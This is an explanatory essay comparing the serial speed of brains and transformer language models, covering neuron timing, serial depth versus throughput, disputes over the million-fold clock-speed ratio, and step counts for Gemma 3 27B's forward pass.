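# Comparing the serial speed of brains and transformer language models

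## Neurons, processors and language models: the background

Serial speed is how fast a system performs operations that must happen one after another. Comparisons of brains with computers often begin with the speed of their parts. A processor's clock ticks about once a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) or somewhat faster. A neuron, the cell that carries signals in the brain, fires perhaps a hundred times a second when active. So the processor ticks about ten million times for each signal the neuron sends.

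A chatbot writes only a few dozen words a second, although the clock of the processor it runs on ticks a billion times in that second. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 75 English words. Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, writes 52.8 tokens a second, or about 40 words, according to the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 tokens, or nearly 60 words. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of measurements on Anthropic's strongest public model, gives 103 tokens, or about 77 words. All three models write faster than anyone types.

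Both sets of numbers are correct, but a clock tick and a token involve very different amounts of work. One tick is enough for something like a single addition. One token takes a vast number of additions and multiplications, and the hardware does many of them in parallel and others in strict order. The brain also combines parallel and serial work, but in different proportions.

### What a neuron does

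*Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, describes a typical neuron as having three working parts. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, the cell body combines them, and a fibre called the axon carries the result away. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. Each signal is a spike, an electrical pulse of about a tenth of a volt that lasts one or two milliseconds. A given neuron's spikes all look alike, so what matters is their number and timing.

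At most synapses, a spike triggers the release of a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and opens channels in the receiving cell, shifting its voltage by about a millivolt. The receiving neuron fires only when its voltage has risen 20 to 30 millivolts above the resting level. Gerstner and colleagues put the number of incoming spikes needed at about 20 to 50, all within a short window. After firing, the neuron cannot fire again for a moment, however strong the input.

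A neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, often connects to more than 10,000 others. It sends each spike to all of them in parallel, and each of them adds up many inputs at once. But a neuron cannot respond to a spike until it arrives. A neuron stage, in which one neuron receives input, integrates it and passes a signal to the next, takes roughly 5 to 10 milliseconds. Distance can add to that time, since axons range from a tiny fraction of an inch to about a metre long, according to BrainFacts' *The Neuron* (2012).

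The figure of 100 spikes a second in the opening comparison applies to a highly active neuron. *Optimizing BCPNN Learning Rule for Memory Access*, a paper on a brain-like memory network, gives rates of up to 100 a second for active neurons recorded in experiments, with an average of around 20. Most neurons fire less often than that. In *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) cite an estimate that the energy supply of a primate's neocortex can sustain 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, but also cite cells that reach 500 a second or more. Rates can be even higher in short bursts. *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex* reports peak rates averaging 746 a second, calculated from the gaps between consecutive spikes, among 18 cells in one monkey that were probably of a fast-firing type.

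### What a language model does

A processor's clock is a regular electrical signal that synchronizes its circuits, and each tick is called a clock cycle. An arithmetic unit can add or multiply two numbers in one or a few cycles. AI chips contain thousands of these units working simultaneously, so the clock rate alone gives little idea of how much arithmetic a chip does.

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of similar blocks called layers. A layer usually has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens in the text, followed by a feedforward part, which works on each token separately. The text enters the first layer as lists of numbers, one list per token. Each layer changes the numbers and passes the result to the next layer, up to the top of the stack. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it usually produces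 one new token.

Within a layer, the hardware can process all the tokens of a question in parallel, but each layer needs output from the one before it. Writing an answer adds another sequence of steps, because the model appends each new token to the text and runs another forward pass to get the next one. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore takes about a thousand passes in a row, although the model could read a question of the same length in a single pass.

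Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) emphasize this difference in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. A transformer uses the same number of layers in every pass, whatever the question, which limits how much step-by-step work it can do in one pass. A model that keeps writing can exceed that limit, because every token brings another pass that builds on the earlier ones. Chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer and then reads back as input, makes use of this. OpenAI calls the units of this text reasoning tokens and does not show them as part of the answer.

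Users notice the tokens a model writes before its answer mainly as a wait. Artificial Analysis measured a wait of 231.55 seconds for the first token of the answer from Claude Fable 5.2 at its "max" setting. At 103 tokens a second, that is enough time to write nearly 24,000 tokens, though some of it may go to other things, such as reading the question.

### Serial and parallel work

Suppose there are 1,024 numbers to add up. A single adder can keep a running total by adding the second number to the first, then the third to that result, and so on. This takes 1,023 additions, and each one after the first depends on the total from the one before.

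With 512 adders working side by side, 1,024 numbers can be summed in 10 rounds. In the first round, the adders add the numbers in pairs, which leaves 512 sums. In the second, 256 of the adders add those sums in pairs, which leaves 256. The list keeps halving until one number is left after the tenth round. The adders still perform 1,023 additions in total (512 + 256 + ... + 1), as a single adder would, but they finish in 10 rounds instead of 1,023.

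A serial step is an operation that cannot start until the one before it has finished. Serial depth is the number of serial steps on the longest chain of dependent operations in a computation. Adding 1,024 numbers with a running total has a serial depth of 1,023, but adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs until one remains, reduces it to 10 because no number goes through more than ten additions. *Work & Span*, a set of lecture slides from Utrecht University, defines "work" as the time a job takes on one processor and "span", which corresponds to serial depth, as the time it takes on an unlimited number of them. When *n* numbers are added in pairs, the span grows only as the logarithm of *n*, so doubling the list to 2,048 numbers adds just one round.

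Real machines fall somewhere between one processor and an unlimited number. With 32 adders, each could first total its own 32 numbers in 31 additions, and merging the 32 subtotals would take five more rounds, for a total of 36. Using more than 512 adders wouldn't reduce the number of rounds, because 512 are enough to pair every number in the first round, and each later round needs the results of the one before.

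The depth here depends on the method as well as the problem. Theorists also study circuit depth, the least depth that any circuit of a permitted size could achieve for a given problem. Addition is unusually easy to do in parallel because the numbers can be added in any order. Liu and colleagues contrast it, in effect, with balls bouncing in a box. For one ball, a formula directly gives its position after ten seconds. With five balls, each collision affects the next, so finding their positions after the hundredth collision requires working through the ninety-nine before it. Liu and colleagues also point out that many easy Sudoku puzzles may need the same total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones, where a solver can fill in many blanks independently.

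The argument has limits, which the paper states openly. It concerns problems in general, so a particular case may have a shortcut, and an approximate answer may need far fewer steps than an exact one. It also relies on the unproven belief, held by nearly all complexity theorists, that some problems a computer can solve in reasonable time have no fast parallel solution. The number of sequential steps also depends on the question as well as the system. A computer has to follow the collisions in sequence to track every particle of gas in a room, but not to find the temperature.

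Depth is a number of steps, so the time a computation takes also depends on how long each step lasts. If each round of the paired addition takes one nanosecond, the total is ready 10 nanoseconds after the numbers arrive. This is the latency, the time from the start of a computation to its result. An engineer could give each round its own row of adders, 1,023 adders in all, and send in a new list every nanosecond. The first row starts on the new list while the second row works on the previous one, as on an assembly line. Once every row is busy, a total comes out every nanosecond, or a billion per second. This is the throughput, the total work finished per second, counting everything done in parallel. The latency is still 10 nanoseconds. A second assembly line would double the throughput without changing the latency.

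Throughput is easy to mistake for serial speed, in both brains and chatbots. Marblestone and colleagues put the human brain at roughly 80 billion neurons and mention that some authors assume an average of 5 spikes a second per neuron. Multiplying the two gives a throughput of 400 billion spikes a second, which does not help in working out how soon a signal gets from one end of a chain of neurons to the other. Likewise, a data centre that serves thousands of people produces far more tokens a second than any one of them receives. The figure of 103 tokens a second for Claude Fable 5.2 is for the output that one user sees. Each of those tokens can ordinarily be produced only after the previous one, so the figure is much closer to a measure of serial speed.

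### The order of work for a comparison

The adding machine is a simple case because everyone agrees on what a step is. Comparing a brain with a transformer requires choosing a unit first, and the choice is debatable. For the transformer, a step could be a clock cycle, a layer or a whole forward pass. For the brain, the neuron stage is an obvious candidate, but a step could also be a larger process that involves many neurons in turn. No pair of units matches perfectly. A layer, for instance, contains several operations that have to happen in order, so counting it as one step leaves out some of the serial depth.

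Once the unit is chosen, the serial depth *D* of a computation, such as producing one token or recognising a picture, is the number of such steps on its longest chain. Operations that run side by side do not add to this count, however many there are. If the computation has latency *T*, its serial rate is *D*/*T*, the number of serial steps completed per second. The paired addition completes 10 rounds in 10 nanoseconds, so its serial rate is a billion rounds per second. A serial rate for a brain or a model is likewise meaningful only if the unit is stated.

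A system with a higher serial rate can still finish later, because it may need many more steps for the same job, so the result needs checking against real tasks. If a job takes *D* serial steps and every step takes the same time *t*, the whole job takes *D* × *t*. A system that needs 50,000 steps of 1 millisecond each finishes in 50 seconds, while one that needs only 1,000 steps of 10 milliseconds each finishes in 10 seconds.

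Similarly, the language model Claude Fable 5.2 writes at a respectable pace, but Artificial Analysis found that it took 44.1 minutes per task on a set of nine tests, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models. Much of the reason is probably that it wrote 275 million tokens over the whole set, against a median of 72.8 million. Task time is the time a person or an AI system takes to finish a given task to a given standard. The standard matters because Claude Fable 5.2 also had the highest score.

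Which quantity to report depends on the question. A person waiting for a reply cares about latency, while a company with a million documents to process cares mostly about throughput. Whether a model would finish a week's research before a human colleague depends on task time, which can't be calculated from serial rates without also knowing how many steps each would need.

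## Where the million-fold figure comes from and where it fails

A processor's clock ticks about ten million times as often as a neuron fires. This ratio compares individual components, and writers on AI have used it and similar figures to support three different claims. The component claim is that transistors, the tiny switches inside a processor, operate far faster than neurons. The possibility claim is that human-like thinking could run much faster on suitable hardware than in a brain. The present-model claim is that current AI models already think much faster than people.

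Hardly anyone disputes the component claim, but it doesn't establish either of the others, because a calculation that uses fast components can still be slow if it needs enough operations in a row.

### The published ratios

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made an early version of the argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He bases his figure of a million on physics, not on the ratio of a clock rate to a firing rate. The fastest known neurons fire 1,000 times a second, and the fastest axons carry signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse uses more than a million times the minimum energy for an ordinary computation at room temperature. He concludes that it would be physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one, without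 making it smaller or colder, and that it would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds.

The signal speed and the energy figure each remove an obstacle to a million-fold speedup. Signals travelling at the speed of light could cross a machine the size of a brain about two million times faster than neural signals do, so the machine would not have to shrink. A brain uses about 20 watts, and one that ran a million times faster at the same energy per operation would use 20 million watts and have to shed that much heat. Cutting the energy per operation by a factor of a million would bring the total back to 20 watts. This argument supports only the claim that the speedup is physically possible, and Yudkowsky names no design that would achieve it.

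Elsewhere in the chapter he gives the human brain a "characteristic speed of 200Hz", but a brain has no common clock, and 200 times a second is neither a typical firing rate for neurons nor the maximum.

In *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) also wrote that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. He gave no derivation for the figure, and added that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more than speed.

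His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, does contain the division. The passage, which appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, compares a peak of about 200 firings a second for neurons with about 2 billion cycles a second for a microprocessor, a ratio of ten million. Bostrom lists this under the speed of computational elements, one of several hardware advantages open to digital minds. The next item on his list is communication. Axons carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres a second, a ratio of 2.5 million. He infers that the brain has to rely on parallel work because it can't get through a long sequence of operations quickly, but he does not infer that a machine would think ten million times faster.

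*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a separate passage from Bostrom about whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its thinking. At 10,000 times human speed, Bostrom writes, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. His arithmetic is about right, since eight million hours is 913 years. But he assumes these speeds to describe what such a mind could do if it existed. He does not calculate them from the 2 billion cycles, so combining the two passages produces a claim that appears in neither.

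The emulation passage does explain why people care about speed in particular. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would probably find it only a bit sooner than one.

An even larger ratio comes from neuroscience. In *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024) put standard computers up to eight orders of magnitude, or a hundred million times, ahead of the brain in processing information, after comparing nerve impulses, at up to 120 metres a second, with computers working at close to the speed of light. But they give the speed of light as 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> metres a second, which is a hundred times too high (the number is right for centimetres). They don't show the calculation,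 but dividing their figure by 120 gives 250 million, which would account for the eight orders of magnitude. The correct speed gives 2.5 million, the same as in Bostrom's book.

### A thousand operations per spike

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were more cautious in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while unusually fast neurons spike only a hundred times a second. They argue that even if it took 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike, a machine on modern hardware could emulate human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster.

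The arithmetic works. At a billion operations a second, 1,000 operations in a row take a microsecond, a millionth of a second. A neuron that fires 100 times a second produces a spike every 10 milliseconds, which is 10,000 microseconds. In general, if the machine performs *f* operations a second, the neuron fires *r* times a second and one spike requires *k* operations in a row, the machine is faster by a factor of

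*f* / (*k* × *r*).

If *f* is a billion and *r* is 100, the machine is faster by the familiar factor of ten million when *k* is 1, by 10,000 when *k* is 1,000, and still by 100 when *k* is 100,000. It loses its advantage only when *k* reaches ten million.

The result also depends on the firing rate, which is a poor measure of the brain's speed. Using the average peak rate of the fast-spiking monkey cells mentioned earlier, 746 spikes a second, would reduce the factor from 10,000 to about 1,300. Using the average of 20 a second for active neurons would raise it to 50,000, and using the energy-based estimate of 0.16 a second would raise it to more than six million. That last result makes no sense as a measure of thinking speed, because a neuron that seldom fires can still respond promptly when its input arrives. The neuron stage is a better unit because it measures how soon one neuron's signal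 can affect the next. At 5 to 10 milliseconds per stage, the factor is 5,000 to 10,000, so the book's figure holds up reasonably well.

The book's online supplement describes neurons less carefully. Its page *How smart could a superintelligence get?* changes "unusually fast neurons" to "even the fastest biological neurons" but keeps the figure of a hundred spikes a second. That is wrong, and Yudkowsky's own 2008 chapter gave 1,000 a second for the fastest neurons. Using that number would cut the advantage to 1,000-fold.

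The same page explains more clearly what the 1,000 operations are. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a very simple model of a brain, in which each neuron is either firing or silent. Transistors could store the pattern of firing, and fixed circuits could compute the next pattern from the current one. Such a device would run at transistor speeds. They concede that it would probably be too crude to do what a brain does, and that with fixed circuits it couldn't learn. So they suppose that each neuron's state takes hundreds of transistors to represent, and that these must change 1,000 times in series for every spike, each change depending on the one before.

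The 1,000 is therefore a serial depth, not the total number of changes. Treating each change as a full clock cycle favors the brain in the comparison, because a signal usually passes through several transistors in one cycle.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the allowance covers passing on a spike's effect but leaves out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They know of no agreed figure for that computation, but would be surprised if the shortest possible chain were much longer than 1,000. If it added 1,000, the advantage would fall to 5,000-fold, and if it added 100,000, to about 99-fold. The figure of 10,000 thus rests partly on their judgement about neurons, although the possibility claim would hold even with a large error in the figure.

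### Why a clock cycle is the wrong unit for a model

None of this shows how fast an existing AI model thinks. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil (2024) objected to using clock speed to measure this. He accepts that the chips that run AI models have clocks of about a billion cycles a second, but argues that no useful computation on such a chip finishes in one cycle. By his figures, even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes thousands of cycles, and a model has to perform many of these in a row to write one token.

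He estimated that this limits a typical large model to about 50 tokens a second when each token depends on the one before. The 2026 models in the previous section write 53 to 103 tokens a second, so his estimate is still accurate to within a factor of about two. At 50 tokens a second, the clock ticks 20 million times per token. Each token takes 20 milliseconds, as long as two spikes from a neuron firing 100 times a second. Tokens and spikes are very different, so this does not mean that brains and models are equally fast. But the ten-million-fold ratio can disappear when the machine's speed is measured in the tokens it produces instead of clock ticks.

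Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense, and argued for comparing throughput instead. Readers disagreed in the comments, and one calculated that 50 tokens a second is roughly 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily 100 times what an average programmer writes. Erdil then narrowed his position, replying that AIs can think faster than humans but not ten million times faster, and that a fair comparison has to account for quality.

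He gave an example of how much the ratio depends on the task. A person typing quickly writes perhaps one word a second, and a language model about 20, but a computer multiplies large whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than a person. It's hard to see how a single "speed of thought" could cover both. Quality matters too, since a model with fewer layers writes faster but usually worse. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, produced tokens faster than its more capable successor GPT-4, but if output speed alone measured speed of thought, a pocket calculator would think faster than either.

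A commenter replied that the comparison makes sense for tasks that both systems can do, and estimated that language models do those tasks 10 to 100 times faster than people. Another agreed that dividing a billion by 100 is the wrong calculation, but was confident that future AIs would think and act at least 10 to 100 times faster than humans. Erdil doubted that this claim was defined well enough to be true. He thought that if something like it did come true, it would be because of greater throughput or better software.

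The same commenter could not recall hearing anyone say that current AIs think many orders of magnitude faster than people. Erdil pointed to a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. As he recalled it, Yudkowsky argued that processors run at a billion cycles a second and brains at 1 to 100, and that processors had not yet outperformed brains only because they were running "spreadsheet algorithms" instead of the brain's. But this is the possibility claim, because it concerns what processors could do with a different algorithm. Erdil's objection defeats the present-model claim when that claim rests on clock speed. It has less force against Yudkowsky's argument, though it suggests that the number of cycles per useful operation on real hardware, and therefore *k*, may be large.

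The clock rate is still useful for converting a number of cycles into seconds. As one of Erdil's critics pointed out, a given circuit running at a thousandth of its clock rate takes exactly a thousand times as long. But the clock rate doesn't determine the number of cycles, which the simple ratio leaves out.

### Why a spike is the wrong unit for a thought

The same critic also objected to the brain's side of the ratio, because the gap between a neuron's spikes, which he put at 10 milliseconds to a second, is not generally the time that a useful piece of thinking takes. Farisco and colleagues give figures that support this. A synapse causes a delay on the order of milliseconds, but many such delays add up, so psychological timescales run from about 50 to 200 milliseconds. A signal from the senses may take around 300 milliseconds to reach consciousness.

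Suppose a piece of thinking takes a brain 300 milliseconds. A processor running at a billion cycles per second completes 300 million cycles in that time, so it is faster than the brain only if it can do the same thinking in a chain of fewer than 300 million cycles. To be 10,000 times faster, it would have to finish within 30,000 cycles, and to be ten million times faster, within 30. A single multiplication of the kind language models use can take about 8 cycles, so 30 cycles would allow only three in a row.

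Both objections can be right at once. Two units that are both too small leave the ratio unchanged only if the machine needs as many clock cycles for a piece of thinking as the brain needs spike intervals, and there is no reason to expect this. Erdil replied that the objection was one more reason not to use the ratio.

The brain's side of the comparison matters to both the possibility claim and the present-model claim, because both compare a machine's thinking time with a person's. It does not affect the component claim, which is not about thinking.

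### The dispute over the 2025 book

In late 2025, critics attacked the 10,000-fold passage in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. One, writing as EigenGender, called it an "egregious error", and another called it utterly false. Max Harms, who thought its facts were sound, asked people online to explain what was wrong with the passage.

EigenGender objected that serial computation is not a sensible measure, and that one spike probably represents far more computation than the book allows. Harms agreed that the brain might be doing something much richer than simple arithmetic at each synapse. Doubling the arithmetic would double the time on a machine of fixed size, but a large enough machine could do the extra arithmetic in parallel, so the total would not limit its speed. Harms asked whether it was obvious that a single spike needs more than 1,000 operations in series.

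Another critic thought the total number of transistor operations was probably well over 1,000 and would not rule out billions. The critic's low estimate assumed one arithmetic operation per synapse per spike, with about 1,000 synapses per neuron, and each arithmetic operation takes many transistor operations. A defender of the book replied that the book's figure of 1,000 refers to operations in a row, however many transistors take part in each. He estimated that a circuit for multiplying two 16-bit numbers contains about 5,000 logic gates, or 20,000 transistors at four per gate. But a multiplication takes only about 8 clock cycles, so 1,000 cycles leave time for 125 multiplications in sequence.

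The defenders have the stronger argument, as the paired addition from the previous section shows. Suppose a neuron has 1,024 inputs, and the machine must multiply each by the strength of its synapse and then add the results. With enough hardware, it can do all the multiplications in parallel and the additions in ten rounds of pairs. If a multiplication and an addition each take 8 cycles, the whole job takes 88 cycles. A neuron with 10,000 inputs would need only four more rounds, for a total of 120 cycles. Real neurons may well do more than multiply and add, but the number of synapses alone is no reason to think that 1,000 operations in series are too few.

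The total amount of arithmetic matters again when hardware is limited, because a shortage of arithmetic units lengthens the wait, as it did with the 32 adders. One participant imagined 7,000 neurons, all connected to one another, and treated one round of spikes as the multiplication of two tables of 7,000 by 7,000 numbers. A leading AI chip, the H100, would need about a millisecond for this, or roughly a million cycles, a thousand times the book's allowance. Another participant pointed out that the spikes form a single list of 7,000 numbers, so the chip would only have to multiply a list by a table, which takes 7,000 times less arithmetic. Even by the uncorrected estimate, the chip would finish in a tenth of the 10 milliseconds that the example allows for a round of spikes.

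The critic who had called the passage utterly false already believed that AIs could run quite a bit faster than humans, and objected only to using the transistor comparison to show it. After reading the defenders' explanation, he withdrew the objection and called the book's argument "directionally correct". The critic who had mentioned billions of operations told him he should not have withdrawn it. Some defenders preferred to argue for the same conclusion from power density.

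Harms himself cautioned that moving information might limit speed more than processing it does. He still thought machines would be faster, since even fast nerve fibres carry signals at only about 100 metres a second, while wires carry them at more than half the speed of light.

Nobody in the exchange had a measured value for *k*. One participant suggested that the natural counterpart of a transistor operation is the binding of a protein, which happens on a far smaller scale than a spike. *k* could be much greater than 1,000 if a faithful emulation had to reproduce long chains of such events in order, or much smaller if it only had to reproduce when each neuron fires. Nobody knows which level of detail human-quality thinking requires, so the possibility claim has no firm number.

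Part of the disagreement came from the phrase "modern hardware". One participant suspected many readers took it to mean the AI chips now in data centres, running current language models, and said the 10,000-fold figure was obviously wrong on that reading. Yudkowsky and Soares meant modern transistors in whatever arrangement suits the job, including circuits that nobody has built. A figure for an existing model has to be based on the operations that model performs in sequence.

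## Counting the serial steps in a transformer's forward pass

Anyone who knows a model's design can count the serial steps in its forward pass without running it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a detailed count for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The same pass is 62 steps long if a step is a layer, 373 if it is a matrix multiplication, and up to 11,662 if it is an elementary arithmetic operation.

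### One pass, step by step

The model first converts each token into a list of 5,376 numbers. Most of the computation after that is matrix multiplication, which turns one list of numbers into another. Each number in the new list is a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one.

A layer begins with attention. It first normalizes each token's list by rescaling the numbers to a standard overall size. Three matrix multiplications then produce three new lists for each token, called its query, key and value. These multiplications use the same input, so they can run in parallel and count as one serial step. The second multiplication in the chain compares each token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, and scores how relevant each one is. The layer converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and a third multiplication uses those weights to mix the values. A fourth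 turns the mixture back into a list of 5,376 numbers, which the layer adds to the list it started with.

The feedforward part then expands the list to 21,504 numbers with a fifth multiplication, applies a simple function to each number, and shrinks the list back to 5,376 numbers with a sixth. The layer also adds this result to the running list, and the next layer starts from the updated list.

Each layer therefore has six matrix multiplications that must happen in order, so 62 layers have 372. One more after the last layer produces a score for every possible next token, for a total of 373.

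### Where one layer ends

Serial steps are most commonly counted in layers, but the word "layer" has no fixed meaning. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) uses "layer" for the attention and feedforward parts together and "sublayer" for each part. *FFN Fusion* (Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues, 2025) calls each part a layer and the pair a block. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers by the first definition and 124 by the second.

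The amount of serial work per layer also varies between designs. In GPT-J and Google's PaLM, two older language models, the attention and feedforward parts of a layer receive the same input and run side by side, and the model adds their results at the end. The longest chain in such a layer has four matrix multiplications instead of six, because the feedforward part does its two while attention does its four. A 62-layer model of this kind would need about a third fewer matrix multiplications in a row than Gemma 3 27B, which also has 62 layers.

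Bercovich and colleagues at NVIDIA made a similar change to a model after its training. They started with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, and used an automatic search to remove many of its attention parts. This left 50 feedforward parts in a row with no attention between them. Ordinarily, each would work on the output of the one before. The team instead gave groups of them the same input and added up their outputs, which is mathematically the same as using one much wider feedforward part. They merged 49 of the 50 parts into four this way.

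The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 84.23 to 82.76, and further training raised it to 85.17. Bercovich and colleagues say that deleting the 49 parts would have damaged the model severely, so the parts were doing useful work, but most of that work didn't have to happen in order. The team also found early signs that whole blocks, including attention, can sometimes run in parallel.

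### Circuit depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count steps much smaller than a layer, which avoids having to define a layer. They treat the network as a circuit of wires, each carrying one number, and gates, each performing one simple operation. A gate may combine two numbers by adding them, multiplying them, picking the larger or smaller, or applying any other operation for which grouping doesn't matter. It may also apply a function such as a square root or an exponential to a single number, provided the function is smooth or made of smooth pieces. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

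Adding *n* numbers in pairs takes log<sub>2</sub> *n* steps, rounded up, as with the 1,024 numbers. A matrix multiplication takes one step for all the products and log<sub>2</sub> *n* steps, rounded up, for all the sums, because the sums run in parallel. For a list of 5,376 numbers, log<sub>2</sub> *n* is about 12.4, so the sums take 13 steps and the whole multiplication takes 14.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

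- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies the four numbers it receives by weights (1 step), adds the products (2 steps) and again replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), for a total of 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), for a total of 3.

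The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of the hidden layers to eight units would add only two steps, one for each sum.

Many different circuits can compute the same function *f*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a network as the depth of the shallowest one:

Depth(*f*) = min<sub>*C*</sub> max<sub>*P*</sub> length(*P*),

where *C* is any permitted circuit that computes *f*, and *P* is any path through that circuit. A permitted circuit may not be larger than some polynomial in the number of parameters, meaning that its size can grow no faster than a fixed power of that number. Without a limit, a gigantic circuit could store the right output for every possible input and simply look it up. Its depth would then depend on the length of the input and not on how much calculation the network does. For current transformers the limit makes little difference, because their inputs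 are so long that the lookup table would usually be deeper than the network itself.

The "opaque serial depth" in the paper's title is the greatest serial depth between one human-readable output and the next. An ordinary chatbot produces a readable token after every pass, so its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass, even though generating more tokens adds serial steps. A model that loops through its layers several times before each token has a greater opaque serial depth.

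### The count for Gemma 3 27B

In 52 of Gemma 3 27B's 62 layers, each token can attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. In the other ten, it can attend to the whole text, up to about 128,000 tokens. For one of these ten layers and a text of maximum length, the rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the following chain.

| Operation | Serial steps |
|---|---|
| Normalize the input | 19 |
| Compute queries, keys and values | 14 |
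| Normalize queries and keys | 13 |
| Add position information and rescale | 3 |
| Compare queries with keys | 8 |
| Turn scores into weights | 19 |
| Mix the values | 18 |
| Compute the output of attention | 14 |
| Normalize it and add it to the running list | 20 |
| Normalize the input to the feedforward part | 19 |
| Run the feedforward part | 32 |
| Normalize its output and add it to the running list | 20 |
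| **Total** | **199** |

Turning scores into weights and mixing the values are the only two of these operations whose step counts depend on the length of the text, because both involve sums over all the tokens in view. If the text has *T* tokens, each sum takes log<sub>2</sub> *T* steps, so the layer takes 165 + 2 log<sub>2</sub> *T* steps. A layer that sees only 1,024 tokens takes 165 + 20 = 185 steps.

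The 52 layers with the shorter attention range therefore take 9,620 steps, and the other ten take 1,650 + 20 log<sub>2</sub> *T*. Looking up each token's first list of numbers takes 19 steps, the final normalization takes another 19, and scoring the possible next tokens takes 14. The total is 11,322 + 20 log<sub>2</sub> *T*, so doubling the length of a text adds only 20 steps. At full length, log<sub>2</sub> *T* rounds up to 17, which gives a total of 11,662 steps.

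This unit also distinguishes designs that have the same number of layers. If the layer in the table ran its two parts in parallel, as layers in GPT-J and PaLM do, its longest chain would fall from 199 steps to 128.

11,662 is an upper bound, because it is the depth of one circuit for the forward pass, and a shallower one may exist. Finding the shallowest is probably infeasible for a network of this size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that counts the steps from a model's code, and it gives 14,856 for the same model. The program doesn't use some shortcuts that a person would notice. For example, when a constant is added to a sum of six products, the program counts the sum first and then the addition of the constant, for five steps in all. Treating the constant as a seventh number in the sum takes four.

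A real chip has a limited number of arithmetic units, like the machine with 32 adders, so it can need more serial steps than the bound.

### A second count of the same model

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a variant of the measure in 2026. It sets the size limit at 10<sup>26</sup> gates and uses a much more powerful gate, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers as long as the result is also a 32-bit number. For a standard transformer, the depth comes to roughly

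layers × (4⌈log<sub>2</sub> hidden size⌉ + ⌈log<sub>2</sub> sequence length⌉ + 17).

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and the hidden size is the length of each token's list of numbers, which is 5,376 in Gemma 3 27B. The formula is for models in which the feedforward part expands this list fourfold, each attention head (one of the parallel units that share the work of attention) uses lists of about 128 numbers, and every layer can attend to the whole text. Gemma 3 27B meets the first two conditions, since its feedforward part expands the list to 21,504 numbers (4 × 5,376) and its heads use lists of 128, but only ten of its 62 layers can attend to the whole text.

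Ignoring that last mismatch gives 62 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17), or 62 × 86 = 5,332 steps. A closer estimate uses 10 instead of 17 for the sequence length in the 52 layers that see only 1,024 tokens. Those layers then take 79 steps each, which lowers the total to 4,968. Both totals are less than half of 11,662.

Most of the gap comes from normalization. In the table above, the five normalizations take 89 of the 199 steps. Normalizing a list mainly means multiplying every entry by the same factor, so the next matrix multiplication can start on the original list and apply the factor once it is ready. Redwood's count uses this shortcut, which leaves only a few steps per normalization. The shortcut is also possible with the simpler gates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so their bound could probably be lowered too.

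The rest of the gap comes from the more powerful gates. A single gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the products and replace a negative result with zero in one step instead of three. Gemma's numbers are also only 16 bits each, so two fit on a 32-bit wire, and a gate can combine four numbers in the first round of a sum. Redwood worked out a complete circuit for the smaller Gemma 3 1B using all these shortcuts and counted 1,954 steps, compared with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490. The short formula gives 1,976, so it is a good approximation for this model.

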